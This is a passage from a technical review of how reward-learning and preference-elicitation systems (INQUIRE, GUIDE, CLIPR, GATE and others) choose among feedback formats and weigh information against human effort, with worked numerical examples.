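All these selectors look only one question ahead. Planning the best sequence of questions is NP-hard in general, as Bıyık and colleagues point out, so the computation quickly becomes impractical as the sequence grows. For some problems, choosing the best next step is provably close to the best plan. The usual proof requires that earlier answers never make a question more informative, and information gain does not meet that condition. For example, a comparison that only one of four equally likely candidates would answer differently provides 0.81 bits, but it provides a full bit if another answer has already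 narrowed the four to that candidate and one other. A selector that looks one step ahead can therefore pass over a less informative question that would have made the next one much more informative.

The calculation also covers only the reward functions and movements that the program has sampled. With 200 equally weighted candidates, for example, no answer can appear to provide more than 7.6 bits of information, even if it would really provide more. INQUIRE's movements come from random actions, which seldom produce skilled behaviour, so the sample may contain nothing like what a competent person would show. The simulated teacher had the same limitation, because it demonstrated the best movement in its own sample. We therefore can't learn much about a skilled human teacher from either the robot's estimate of a demonstration's value or the simulated demonstration itself.

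Larger samples take longer to search. Fitzgerald and colleagues cut short some of the runs that used only approval queries because the computation took too long. In DemPref's user study, the program needed about 45 seconds to generate each comparison, and several participants complained about the wait.

The simulated teacher in the INQUIRE tests always gave the best answer it could find, but real people make mistakes that depend on the format. A clumsy demonstration may still complete the task, while a mistaken yes or no gives the robot the opposite of what the person meant. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest giving each format its own β in future work. Without this change, a wrong model of the person could lead the robot to choose the wrong format as well as the wrong reward function.

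### Neural networks and language models

More recent systems use far richer models of reward, but most still leave the format to the designer. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes active learning for language models as choosing which comparisons to ask about and which annotators to ask. In robotics, Merker and colleagues keep the fixed order of human teaching followed by comparisons, but add to each comparison an explanation of which features to look at. In a user study, the explanations and the better-aimed comparisons each improved the learned reward, and each made the other more effective. The standard formula would not capture this effect, because it gives a query the same score however the robot presents it, unless the designer also models how the explanation changes the answer.

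*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) describes a difficulty that designers may meet if they use a neural reward model, such as MAVRL from Baur and colleagues, to choose formats. When outcomes have many dimensions, the feedback leaves large regions almost unconstrained, and candidate reward functions can disagree sharply there only because they extrapolate differently. Choosing queries by information gain favours those regions because of this disagreement. In simulations, a rule that concentrated on the boundary between preferred and rejected outcomes performed better. With several formats available, the same weakness could favour whichever format has queries that extend furthest into the unconstrained regions.

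*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) is a closer successor to INQUIRE. Its system interviews an investor in ordinary language and recommends a portfolio. It first works out which considerations matter, such as risk or fees. At every turn after that, it chooses among three types of question: a comparison between two portfolios, a question about a rule the investor might hold, and a question about which of two considerations matters more. The program scores all the candidate questions by expected information gain, and a language model puts only the highest-scoring one into words.

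Unlike the robots, GUIDE scores a question by how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the ranking of the portfolios. It keeps 200 weighted guesses about the investor's priorities, but a question that would sharpen those guesses without making the ranking more certain scores zero. This keeps the interview focused on the decision.

Tiwari and colleagues found that always choosing the question with the highest score was not enough once the types of question differed. This rule can favour a type whose predicted gains are large but rarely occur. A very informative answer can also concentrate nearly all the probability on a few guesses, which makes it harder for the program to learn from later answers. They therefore adjust the scores to reflect how well each type has recently reduced uncertainty and to give some weight to exploration. For comparisons, the program can also check whether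 asking one question would allow it to ask a better one next.

In the tests, a language model played five kinds of investor, each in 50 simulated interviews of 15 questions. The program chose from 75 portfolios, and the researchers measured regret, which is how much less the recommended portfolio was worth to the investor than the best one. Over the first five questions, the full system did as well as or better than a version that could ask only for comparisons. After that, its recommendations to two of the investors, a young risk-taker and a cautious retiree, began to fluctuate. The version limited to comparisons improved more steadily and finished with lower regret for both.

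Tiwari and colleagues' explanation is specific to choosing between formats. Late in an interview, a type of question the program has not used for a while can look informative, but its answer can worsen an estimate that was already good.

The mixture's early advantage also varied between investors. The researchers calculated how much of the initial regret each version removed per question, up to its best recommendation. The mixture was ahead for four of the five investors, but for two of them the lead was negligible (0.246 against 0.245, and 0.248 against 0.244). For the fifth, who wanted a globally balanced portfolio, comparisons alone removed regret more than twice as fast. The system's good start did not come from the mixture. Average regret after one question was 0.278 with all the question types and 0.279 with comparisons only, because both versions began from the same survey data about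 real investors and searched for relevant considerations in the same way.

Tiwari and colleagues recommend the full set of question types when questions are few or costly, and a simpler set for longer interviews.

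## Asking about features and asking in words

Two of the three question types in GUIDE are feature queries, which are about what matters to the investor rather than which portfolio is better. A single answer can teach a learner a lot because it applies to every option that has the feature. Some of the clearest measurements of this effect come from text classification, in which a program learns to sort documents into categories and treats each word or short phrase as a feature.

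### One word in place of many documents

Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, give the example of a program that has to pick out news reports about Hurricane Mitch. The word "storm" appears in half of those reports, but also in three quarters of the reports about Hurricane George. "Mitch" appears in 42 per cent of the reports on Mitch and in none of those on George. A person could identify "Mitch" as a useful word without reading any of the reports. A program given only two labelled reports has no basis for singling it out, because the reports differ in many words. It spreads its weight over all of those words and needs many more labelled reports to find out which ones matter. If it is told that "Mitch" matters, it can concentrate its weight on that word immediately.

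Eight people with little knowledge of the topics judged both words and documents. They took 2.8 seconds on average to decide whether a word was useful and 14.3 seconds to categorise a document. They recognised 65 per cent of the 20 most useful words and phrases for each topic, while a program trained on 50 labelled documents found 38 per cent.

The researchers then replayed these judgements in a simulation. In each round, the program asked for the category of one document and showed up to ten words for the person to mark as relevant. It multiplied the counts of the marked words by ten, which made the classifier rely on them more without discarding words the person had missed. The table gives the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the program finds most of the relevant documents and includes few irrelevant ones.

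| Topic | 7 documents | 7 documents and word judgements | 22 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Company earnings | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

At the average speeds, a person would take about four minutes to judge seven documents and 50 words, and a little over five to judge 22 documents. For Hurricane Mitch, judging the words worked better than judging the 15 extra documents. For the other four topics, the extra documents worked slightly better but took slightly more time. A feature query therefore saves the most effort when a few features identify what the person wants.

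After about ten rounds, further questions about words added little, because the program had usually asked about the important ones by then. People also don't always recognise a useful feature. One participant marked "ct" as irrelevant to company earnings and realised that it stood for "cents" only after reading some of the documents. Another confused earnings reports with reports on acquisitions but still picked out words that improved the classifier, so that person's answers about words would have been more reliable than their document labels.

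In *Active Learning by Labeling Features*, Druck, Settles and McCallum (2009) compared the two formats, allowing the same amount of time for each. Their program divided apartment advertisements into 11 fields, such as rent and contact details. If a user says that "call" signals contact details, the program applies this to every advertisement that contains the word, including unlabelled ones. The training method also adjusts the weights of other features that tend to occur with "call".

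In one session, 19 such answers raised accuracy from 46.5 to 67.1 per cent. A program trained on 22 fully labelled advertisements, containing 2,540 words and symbols, reached 66.1 per cent. At the speeds the researchers measured, giving the answers would take under a minute and a half and labelling the advertisements about half an hour, not counting skipped questions or the answers the program started with. After ten simulated minutes, the program that asked about features was 74.6 per cent accurate, compared with 57.9 per cent for the best program that asked for labelled text. The simulated user knew the true labels, but three real users also got better results by labelling features.

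Neither program chose the format. Raghavan and colleagues asked for both kinds of answer in every round, and Druck and colleagues asked only about features. Druck and colleagues did propose mixing query types, but noted that this would require separate estimates of the effort each type takes and of how likely the user was to give a useful reply. They also found expected information gain too slow to calculate, because it meant retraining the program for every possible answer to every question, so they used the program's current uncertainty about the text around each word. In *Closing the Loop*, Settles (2011) later made training fast enough for a person to label words and documents in a single live session.

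### What learners ask and what teachers think of it

Feature queries work well when the features are words, which people can read. A robot's features may be joint angles or distances, so it is less clear that a person could answer questions about them. Cakmak and Thomaz ran two experiments on this in 2012, one with human learners and one with a robot.

In the first, 12 people learned four tasks that stood in for everyday jobs such as making a sandwich or adding salt to food. For each task they watched two demonstrations on video, asked the experimenter at least three questions, and then performed the task with the objects arranged differently. They asked roughly 41 questions each. Feature queries, such as "Does the way in which I grasp this matter?", made up 82 per cent. In another 14 per cent, people sought a verdict on an action, and in only 4 per cent did they request a demonstration.

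The 82 per cent figure is high partly because the researchers counted any general question about some aspect of the task as a feature query. Participants could also replay the videos whenever they liked, so they had less need to request another demonstration. The experiment measured which questions people find natural to ask, and these may not be the ones that would teach a robot most.

It also suggests how a robot could ask about features that have no everyday name. Participants used an action or gesture with 59 per cent of their feature queries. For example, someone asking about the grasp would pick up the block in several ways. A robot can likewise tilt a bottle to different angles and ask whether the angle matters, without describing the rotation of its wrist.

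In the second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, add salt to a salad and pour soda. They moved its arm through each skill twice, and then it asked two scripted questions. It asked approval queries for the cereal, requested demonstrations for the salt, and asked feature queries for the soda, such as "Can I pour at different heights?" Afterwards, the participants ranked the three formats.

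| Format | Ranked smartest | Ranked least smart | Ranked easiest to answer | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval query | 3 | 6 | 10 | 3.3 seconds |
| Demonstration | 2 | 11 | 3 | 24.1 seconds |
| Feature query | 13 | 1 | 5 | 7.2 seconds |

The preference for feature queries as the smartest was statistically significant. Participants said these questions were more abstract and showed that Simon understood the constraints of the task. Approval queries led in ease of answering, but not by a statistically significant margin. Feature queries took longer to answer mainly because some participants, none of them native English speakers, did not understand the question and the experimenter had to repeat it. Without those cases, the average answer time was 4.1 seconds.

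The experiment paired each format with a single skill, so a participant who disliked the questions about salt may have been reacting to the skill rather than the format. Simon also ran no learning program, so the experiment cannot show whether the questions that seemed smartest would have taught it the most. Participants did not agree at all when they ranked the formats by how informative each would be for the robot.

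### A learner that chooses among three formats

Bullard, Thomaz and Chernova (2018), in *Towards Intelligent Arbitration of Diverse Active Learning Queries*, built a program that chooses among demonstration, label and feature queries. It learns to recognise main dishes, snacks, fruit and beverages from camera images and simulated sensor readings. Because it learns categories rather than a reward function, the results apply to reward learning only by analogy.

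For each category, the program trains a classifier that estimates the probability that an object belongs to it. In a demonstration query, the program names a category and the teacher picks an example. In a label query, which resembles an approval query, the program picks an object and the teacher names its category. In a feature query, which the program can use only once, the teacher picks the features that help tell the categories apart from a list of 90, including colour, size, weight and distance from the refrigerator.

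The researchers wrote three rules, all of which put the feature query first. One then requested only demonstrations and another only labels. The third requested a small set of demonstrations and then labels. They compared these rules with a decision-theoretic program, which scores its own state of learning, s, as follows:

U(s) = w₁ · D(s) + w₂ · B(s)

D measures how sharply the classifiers separate objects. For each category, the program finds the highest and lowest probabilities the classifier gives to objects in view and takes the difference. D is the average of these differences. If the fruit classifier's highest probability is 0.9, for a banana, and its lowest is 0.2, for a soda can, the difference is 0.7. B measures balance and equals the number of examples in the smallest category divided by the number in the largest. If the smallest category is snacks, with two examples, and the largest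 is fruits, with four, B is 0.5. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each measure counts.

To evaluate a query, the program retrains its classifiers as if it had received each possible answer, calculates U each time, and averages the results, weighted by its estimate of each answer's probability. The feature query has far too many possible answers to try them all, so the program tries only the set of features that an automatic method selects for each category. It asks the highest-scoring query only if the expected U after the answer is higher than the current U. Otherwise it waits a turn.

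Bullard and colleagues measured accuracy on separate test images, with one of the researchers as the teacher. In a lunch-packing task, where each object kept the same form, accuracy levelled off after about 20 questions for the three rules and the decision-theoretic program. Programs that used only demonstrations or only labels took about 40 questions to level off and were still less accurate. In a lunch-preparation task, the food changed form, as when pasta went from a box to a pot to a bowl. The decision-theoretic program and the rules were about equally accurate after 50 questions when the scene changed every turn, but the decision-theoretic program was significantly more accurate than every alternative when the scene changed only every 20 turns.

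That last result reflects timing as much as format. The decision-theoretic program waited for the food to change before asking, which spread its 60 questions over 374 turns. Every other program had to ask each turn, so it used up its 60 questions on many near-identical scenes. A rule that asked about features first and then waited for each change might have done as well, but the researchers did not test one.

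The advantage over the single-format programs came largely from asking about features. A program that chose its queries at random jumped in accuracy whenever it asked about features. In runs where it never asked about them, it did no better than the single-format programs. The experiments therefore support asking about features early, which a designer can arrange without a format selector.

The decision-theoretic program also made a lot of work for the teacher. Demonstrations made up 32 per cent of its questions in the packing task. In the preparation task they made up 38 or 52 per cent, depending on how fast the scene changed, and the higher figure amounts to about 31 of 60 questions. The rule-based approach used eight demonstrations in each task, which was 20 per cent of the questions in packing and 13 per cent in preparation. The formula for U has no term for human effort, so it did not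 discourage the program from asking for so many demonstrations.

### Sharper does not mean more accurate

The program scores itself because it has no labelled test objects to check its progress against. But D can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose the fruit classifier correctly ranks an apple above a soda can, giving the apple 0.6 and the can 0.4, a gap of 0.2. After a few misleading examples, it gives the can 0.95 and the apple 0.05. The gap is now 0.9, so the score has risen sharply although the classifier is wrong about both objects. B doesn't prevent this because it only counts examples.

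This can distort the choice of format, since any format whose answers make the classifiers' predictions more extreme will be rated as valuable, even if the predictions don't become more accurate. It can also stop the questions too early. If the classifiers are wrong but highly confident, the program's score may already be so high that no answer is predicted to improve it. The same classifiers are used to predict the teacher's answers, so if they give a high probability that the can is a fruit, the program will predict that the teacher will say so too.

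Expected information gain also depends on the learner's own beliefs, but if the prior and the model of the person are right, Bayes' rule keeps confidence in line with accuracy on average. D has no such guarantee. In the 2018 tests, accuracy still rose on images the program had not scored itself on, so this risk did not stop it from learning there.

### Copying someone who asks good questions

A year later, *Active Learning within Constrained Environments through Imitation of an Expert Questioner* (Bullard, Schroecker and Chernova, 2019) gave the program a budget of points. A demonstration or a feature query used two points, a label query used one, and waiting used none. The point values were a rough guess at the mental effort each answer takes.

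The new program weighed seven measures. Four concerned learning: D, B, how much its predictions varied between objects, and the gap in probability between its top two categories for an object. The other three were the share of the budget it had spent, the time left, and how long it had gone without asking anything. It is hard to say how many points of budget a slightly better classifier is worth, so the researchers did not set the weights by hand. Instead, one of them acted as an expert questioner for three sessions, and the program treated the expert's choices as demonstrations, using inverse reinforcement learning to find weights that would explain them.

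The expert always asked about features within the first five turns and then relied mainly on label queries, which used the fewest points. The program closely matched this pattern in the training conditions. The researchers then tested it with budgets of 25 or 500 points and sessions of 40 or 150 turns. It was significantly more accurate than all the alternatives in three of the four combinations. With 25 points and 150 turns, it only equalled a version that used just the four learning measures.

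When both budget and time were ample, much of its lead came from asking more. It made 134 queries, while the version with four measures made 22 and the 2018 program made 9. It also came out ahead with few points and few turns, which is better evidence that it had learned to use a budget well. But several of its measures rewarded confident or varied predictions, so it could still treat sharper predictions as more accurate. The weights also came from one person, who knew how the program worked.

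### Turning a remark into evidence

These feature queries rely on a fixed list of features, but people teaching in their own words mix comments on features with praise and instructions. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, studied how a program could learn a reward function from such remarks. They paired 208 people for a game in which one player steered a robot to collect coloured shapes and the other taught. Only the teacher could see what each shape was worth, and the teacher could send comments after each of ten rounds.

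The researchers' program converts a comment into evidence in three steps. It first gives the comment a sentiment score, positive for praise and negative for criticism. Then it works out which features the comment is about:

- "Keep it up excellent" is about what the robot just did, so the program links it to all the shapes the robot collected.
- "Top left would have been better" is about something the robot could have done, so the program links it to the shapes in that corner.
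- "I think Yellow is bad" names a feature directly.

Finally, the program assumes that the sentiment reflects the value of those features:

sentiment = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + noise

Each weight w is the reward the teacher attaches to a feature, and each f is that feature's share of the comment. The program starts with a probability distribution over the weights and updates it by Bayes' rule.

Unlike many methods for learning from critiques, this one gives a likelihood, so a learner could measure the value of a remark in bits. In this model the expected information gain is ½ log₂(1 + V/N), where V is the variance in the learner's prediction of the sentiment before noise is added and N is the noise variance. With the researchers' settings, the first comment about one kind of shape provides 2.8 bits. "Good job", said after the robot has collected five different kinds, provides less, 1.7 bits, because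 the teacher might have been pleased with any of them. Both figures depend on the optimistic assumption that the sentiment score is very precise.

The experiments showed the same difference. The researchers gave the program one type of comment at a time, drawn from many teachers, and measured its average score as a percentage of the best possible. It scored 58.2% with comments that named features, 50.4% with praise and criticism, and 31.7% with statements of what the robot should have done. A mixture of all three scored 52.5%, so adding less informative comments to those that named features lowered the score.

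These figures come from the best version of the program, which made two further assumptions. It assumed that a feature mentioned without a verdict, as in "pink circles", was good, and it gradually reduced the weights of features the teacher did not mention. When it learned from live teachers, it scored 42.8, compared with 44.3 for human learners, who could also see their scores. But the game was simple enough for the program to find colours, shapes and corners by matching words against a list.

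In this game, the teacher chose the form of each remark. Teachers tended to describe features early on, then switched to praise and criticism as the learner improved. This is close to the order in Bullard and colleagues' rules, which put the feature query before questions about particular objects. A format selector could encourage the same order by asking "What matters here?" early and "How was that?" later. To estimate the value of the open question, though, it would have to predict which features the person would mention.

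### Language models that write the questions

A language model can interpret remarks without a word list and can write the questions itself. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. The model questions a user and then applies what it has learned to new decisions. VentureBeat's *How can AI better understand humans* describes several versions of the method. In one, the model invents an example, such as an article about fusion cuisine, and asks whether the user would be interested in it. Another uses yes-or-no questions. The version in the main results asks open questions.

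Li and colleagues report that people's answers to open questions conveyed their preferences better than their own prompts or labelled examples did when the task was recommending content or validating email addresses. The methods did equally well in a moral reasoning task. Users also found that answering the questions took less effort, and said the questions raised considerations they had not thought of. However, the designer chooses which version of the method to use, and the model then chooses only the content of each question.

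More recent systems let the model make other choices, but often not the choice of feedback format. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, which helps an assistant choose between several acceptable actions, such as bringing iced tea or coffee with a sandwich. A language model reads example requests to find preferences that are still unknown, such as whether the user likes cold drinks, and asks the user about them. It then turns the conversation into a short list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold."

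CLIPR's first round of questions depends on self-assessment, as Bullard and colleagues' program does, because the model judges when it has asked enough. After that, the user provides an outside check by accepting or rejecting each decision. If accuracy falls unusually far below its past average, the model decides whether to ask another question. CLIPR adopts revised rules only if they do at least as well as the old ones on decisions the user has already judged. When a simulated user gave deliberately misleading answers, CLIPR rejected 25 of 33 proposed revisions.

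In a study with 30 people, CLIPR's choices matched their preferences 84.0 per cent of the time in familiar kinds of situation, compared with 69.5 per cent for GATE. In unfamiliar kinds, the figures were 87.3 and 85.3 per cent, not a significant difference. CLIPR also learned from the users' verdicts on its decisions, so its lead does not show that its questions were better.

Other work improves the questions within a conversation. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes training a model to ask better follow-up questions. Showing the trained model its earlier questions could improve its performance, but doing the same with an untrained model could make it worse, because it replaced repeated questions with unhelpful ones. In *TO-GATE*, Dou and Liu optimise both the clarifying questions and the response that follows them.

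Designers can also influence the format through instructions. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), the prompt for a comparison system instructs the model to make questions easy to answer by offering scales from 1 to 5 or short lists of options. A prompt in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) is less specific. It lists possible user preference profiles with their probabilities and calls for one clarifying question.

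| System | What the software chooses | What determines the format |
|---|---|---|
| Sumers and colleagues | How to interpret a remark | The teacher |
| GATE | The content of each question | The version the designer selects |
| CLIPR | The preference to ask about, and when to ask | The design, which uses conversation and then verdicts |
| Cold-start comparison system | The content of each question | Mostly the designer's suggestions in the prompt |
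| GUIDE | The question and its type | A program that compares scores across types |

GUIDE is the only one of these systems that compares formats before it asks. A language model that is free to choose its questions may switch between open and yes-or-no questions, but without a score for each format, a designer cannot tell whether it switched for a good reason. The 2023 version of *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* suggested combining free-form questions with explicit measures of uncertainty. GUIDE does something similar, but only for the three types of question it can score, which do not include open requests such as "Tell me what worries you about investing."

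## Charging for human effort and missing answers

Expected information gain measures how much an answer should teach the learner, but not how much effort the answer takes to give. At the speeds Cakmak and Thomaz measured, people could have answered seven approval queries in the time it took to give one demonstration. If a demonstration provides two bits and each approval provides one, two approvals could teach the robot as much as the demonstration in less than a third of the time. A selector that compares single questions by their bits will still request the demonstration. Bullard and colleagues' 2018 program, which also didn't account for effort, requested many demonstrations.

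A designer can counter this by giving each format a penalty for the human effort it requires and weighing that penalty against the information the format provides. Real people sometimes don't answer, which complicates this.

### Effort against information in photographs

*What's It Going to Cost You?* (Vijayanarasimhan and Grauman, 2009) describes a program that learns to recognise objects in photographs. The program can ask someone to label one region of an image, name an object in the image, or outline and label everything in it. Before each request, it estimates the "net worth" of every possible question about every image by weighing the expected improvement against the human effort required.

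The researchers had set out the basic rule a year earlier, in *Multi-Level Active Prediction of Useful Image Annotations for Recognition*:

Value of a request = current risk − expected risk after the answer − cost of the answer

Risk is the expected penalty for the program's mistakes, and the designer sets the penalty for each kind of mistake. To estimate the risk after an answer, the program adds each possible answer to its training data in turn, retrains, and averages the results. When it asks someone to label all 30 regions of an image, there are over a billion possible answers, so it tries only a random sample.

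The researchers weighted each type of request by how long people took to answer it. Clicking on every region that belonged to an object took four times as long as saying whether the object was present. Picking out the relevant pictures from a page of 25 search results took 6.3 times as long.

A single effort estimate for each format ignores large differences between images, since a crowded street takes longer to outline than a cow in a field. In 2009, the researchers therefore predicted the time for each image separately. Their slides, *Cost-Sensitive Active Visual Category Learning*, describe how they collected about 50 timings per training image from online workers and trained a model to predict the time from features such as edge density and how quickly the colours change. The program chose its questions better with these predictions.

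Subtracting the effort from the benefit requires the designer to measure mistakes and effort in the same unit, for example by deciding how many seconds of someone's time are worth spending to avoid one misclassified image. The program can then stop when even the best request has a negative value. Dividing the benefit by the effort doesn't require a common unit, but the result never falls below zero, so the program needs a separate stopping rule.

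The two methods can also lead to different questions. Suppose a full outline reduces risk by 10 units and takes 4 units of effort, while a yes-or-no label reduces it by 3 and takes 1. The outline scores higher under subtraction, by 6 to 2, and the label scores higher under division, by 3 to 2.5. The label is the better choice if the program can find three more that are just as useful, because the four together would reduce risk by 12 for the same effort as the outline. If the remaining labels are much less useful, the outline is better.

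### INQUIRE's prices depend on the unit

INQUIRE, the robot system that chooses among four formats, divides information gain by the logarithm of the cost. Fitzgerald and colleagues assigned a cost of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a comparison and 5 to an approval query. They offered these values only as an example of how a designer might account for time or mental effort, and did not measure them.

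Taking the logarithm narrows the relative gap between the costs. An approval query has a cost of 5 and a demonstration 20, so if the score were gain divided by cost, the system would choose the approval query once it provided 25 per cent of the demonstration's information. INQUIRE divides by the logarithm of the cost instead, which raises the threshold to 54 per cent, because log 5 is 54 per cent of log 20. This threshold depends on the unit of cost, though not on the base of the logarithm. If the costs were in minutes, converting them to seconds would multiply both by 60 and raise the threshold to 80 per cent.

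| Format | Share of a demonstration's information it needs, gain ÷ cost | Share needed, gain ÷ log(cost) | Share needed, gain ÷ log(60 × cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval query | 25% | 54% | 80% |
| Comparison | 50% | 77% | 90% |
| Correction | 75% | 90% | 96% |

Multiplying every cost by 60 adds the same amount to every logarithm, which brings the ratios between the logarithms closer to one. Measuring cost in smaller units therefore makes effort matter less in INQUIRE's choices. Larger units can make the rule fail. Costs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 have the same ratios as the originals, but the logarithm of 1 is zero, so calculating the approval query's score would require dividing by zero. If a cost is below 1, its logarithm is negative, and a more informative question gets a worse score.

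The unit can change which question the pouring robot asks. In the harder version of that example, a demonstration provides 1.5 bits on average and a comparison provides 1 bit. If the person would approve only their favorite pour, asking whether they approve of a low, slow pour also provides 1 bit, because that pour ranks highest under two of the four candidates.

| Question | Gain in bits | Gain ÷ cost | Gain ÷ log(cost) | Gain ÷ log(60 × cost) |
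|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1.5 | 0.075 | 0.50 | **0.21** |
| Comparison | 1 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Approval query | 1 | **0.20** | **0.62** | 0.18 |

The robot asks for approval when effort is measured in the original unit but for a demonstration when it is measured in the smaller one, although neither the effort nor the information has changed. Dividing by the measured effort itself would avoid this, because changing the unit would then scale every score equally.

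When Fitzgerald and colleagues added the prices to their simulations, INQUIRE used a wider mix of formats and generally asked more approval queries. It asked them at the start in the mechanical system, midway through when it had to recover the hidden weights directly, and throughout in the lunar landing. On average across the problems, it learned more accurate weights for a given total cost than the systems that used one format or a fixed order.

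Those other systems ignored the effort values assigned to each format when they chose, so INQUIRE had an advantage on this measure. The researchers also did not test other ways of using these values, such as dividing by the value itself instead of its logarithm. The results show that including effort values moves the choice toward formats that take less effort, but not that the logarithm is a good way to apply them. They also provide little evidence of how well the robot performs after learning this way, since the task performance scores came from the version without effort values.

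### Learning which actions cause harm

INQUIRE assumes that the person always answers. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) dropped that assumption in their method, adaptive feedback selection, described in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*. Anand and colleagues (2026) revised the method and tested it with people in a journal article with the same title.

The robot starts with a specified task but no information about which side effects to avoid. For example, it is programmed to carry an object to a bin by the shortest route, but not to keep clear of a glass bowl on the way. It learns to label each action in each situation, or state, as harmless, mildly harmful or severely harmful. These labels become penalties of 0, 5 and 10, and the robot plans a route that balances the penalties against its length.

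For each format, the robot has two numbers: the probability that the person will answer, written ψ (psi), and the time or mental effort an answer takes, written C. An expert can set these numbers, or the robot can get them from the person beforehand. The researchers assume that any answer the person gives is immediate and accurate.

The robot can use six formats:

| Format | What the person does | How the robot labels the actions |
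|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accepts or rejects an action | Accepted: harmless. Rejected: severe |
| Annotated approval | Also says how harmful a rejected action is | Rejected: mild or severe, as stated |
| Correction | Replaces an unacceptable action | Replacement: harmless. All others: severe |
| Annotated correction | Also says how harmful the robot's action was | Robot's action: mild or severe, as stated |
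| Ranking | Picks the safer of two actions | Picked: harmless. Other: severe |
| Demonstration | Shows a safe action | Robot's planned action: harmless if it matches, otherwise severe |

Converting all the formats to the same labels lets one classifier learn from them, but the labels can be wrong even when the person answers perfectly. If both actions in a ranking are safe, the person picks one at random and the robot labels the other as severely harmful. If there are two safe ways past the bowl and the robot planned to take one, it labels that one as severely harmful when the person demonstrates the other. The reward-rational model of Jeon and colleagues avoids this mistake because it treats a choice only as evidence that one option is probably better than another.

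### Deciding where to ask

The robot first decides which states to ask about. It groups states by similar features, such as whether grass has a puddle, because side effects usually depend on them. It then selects at least one state from every group, and more from the groups where its predictions have been furthest from the person's answers. The researchers call the selected states critical states.

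The program measures the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(p‖q) = Σ p · log(p / q)

Here p contains the shares of actions in a state that the feedback labels harmless, mild and severe, and q contains the shares that the classifier predicts. If the shares match, the divergence is zero. In the researchers' example, the classifier predicted that all four actions in a state were harmless, so its shares were 1, 0 and 0. The person then rejected one action, so the feedback's shares were 0.75, 0 and 0.25. Because of this difference, the robot asks more about similar states.

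Strictly, the divergence in this example is infinite, because the classifier gave severe harm zero probability. A working program has to replace such zeros with small positive numbers, and the choice of numbers will affect how large the divergence appears.

The program chooses states by comparing the new answers with the classifier's predictions before retraining on them, which shows where the classifier was wrong. It scores a format by comparing the answers with the classifier's predictions after retraining. The divergence in this second comparison, averaged over the critical states, is V, which the researchers call the format's information gain.

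V differs greatly from the expected information gain that INQUIRE uses, because V measures how much disagreement remains after the classifier has learned from the answer. Anand and colleagues explain that the divergence after retraining only measures how well the robot has learned from the feedback. A low V can therefore mean that the classifier learned the answers well.

### One formula with two readings

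Anand and Saisubramanian's 2024 version chooses the format with the highest score on this formula:

Score(f) = ψ(f) / (V(f) · C(f)) + √( log t / (n(f) + ε) )

The first part rises with the probability of an answer and falls with the human effort needed to give one. The second part is a bonus for formats the robot has rarely used. Here t is the current round number, n(f) is the number of answers received in format f, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

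V's position in the denominator is surprising, because it makes a format's score fall as its supposed information gain rises. The journal version lists the same terms in the same order, with the multiplication sign between V and C, so it also appears to divide by V. However, its text says that the rule favours formats "known to provide high information gain", which would require multiplying by V.

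Invented values for two formats show how much this matters:

| | Approval | Annotated correction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an answer, ψ | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Remaining disagreement, V | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Cost, C | 1 | 3 |
| First part of the score, dividing by V | **18** | 0.67 |
| First part of the score, multiplying by V | 0.045 | **0.06** |

If the program divides by V, it asks for approval. If it multiplies, it asks for an annotated correction.

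Dividing by V favors formats whose answers the classifier fits well after training. A good fit could mean that the classifier learned something or that the answers contained nothing new. If the robot keeps asking about actions it already classifies correctly as harmless, every yes will match its predictions, V will be low, and approval will score highly. The robot would then keep choosing a weak check because of how the score is calculated, even with no incentive to avoid correction.

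Multiplying by V favors formats whose answers still disagree with the classifier. Some of this disagreement may come from a gap that more questions could fill, but some may come from inconsistent answers. When both actions in a ranking are safe, the person picks one at random, which produces a random label of severe harm. No classifier can learn to predict those labels from the features, so V stays high and ranking continues to look informative.

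The bonus also has a different effect under each reading. With the values above, multiplying gives the annotated correction a lead of only 0.015. If the robot has received five annotated corrections and four approvals by the tenth round, the bonus favours approval by 0.08 and reverses the choice. With scores this small, the robot would mostly rotate through the formats. Dividing gives approval a lead of more than 17, while the bonus in the tenth round is at most about 1.5 for any format that has already received an answer, so the robot would keep asking for approval as long as V stayed low.

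The journal version may contain a misprint. Under its printed condition for repeating the steps, the program continues when the divergence is small, but according to the text it should then stop. The experiments followed the researchers' code, not the printed formula. Under either reading, the divergence before retraining minus the divergence after it would measure learning more directly, and the program already calculates both.

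### When the person does not answer

If someone answers half the time and makes no effort otherwise, the expected information and the expected effort both fall by half. The information per unit of effort stays the same, so the probability of an answer shouldn't affect the choice of format. The probability does matter if an ignored request still interrupts the person or uses up one of a limited number of questions. Adaptive feedback selection takes this second view and deducts the same amount from its budget whether or not an answer comes.

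The steps as printed handle repeated silence badly. V and n both start at zero for every format and change only when an answer arrives. If the person never answers in one format, dividing by V gives that format an infinite score. Multiplying by V still leaves it with a large bonus, because the denominator contains only the small number ε. In both cases, the robot tends to keep asking in the format the person ignores, and its estimate of ψ does not fall. If n counted requests instead of answers, the bonus would shrink with each unanswered request.

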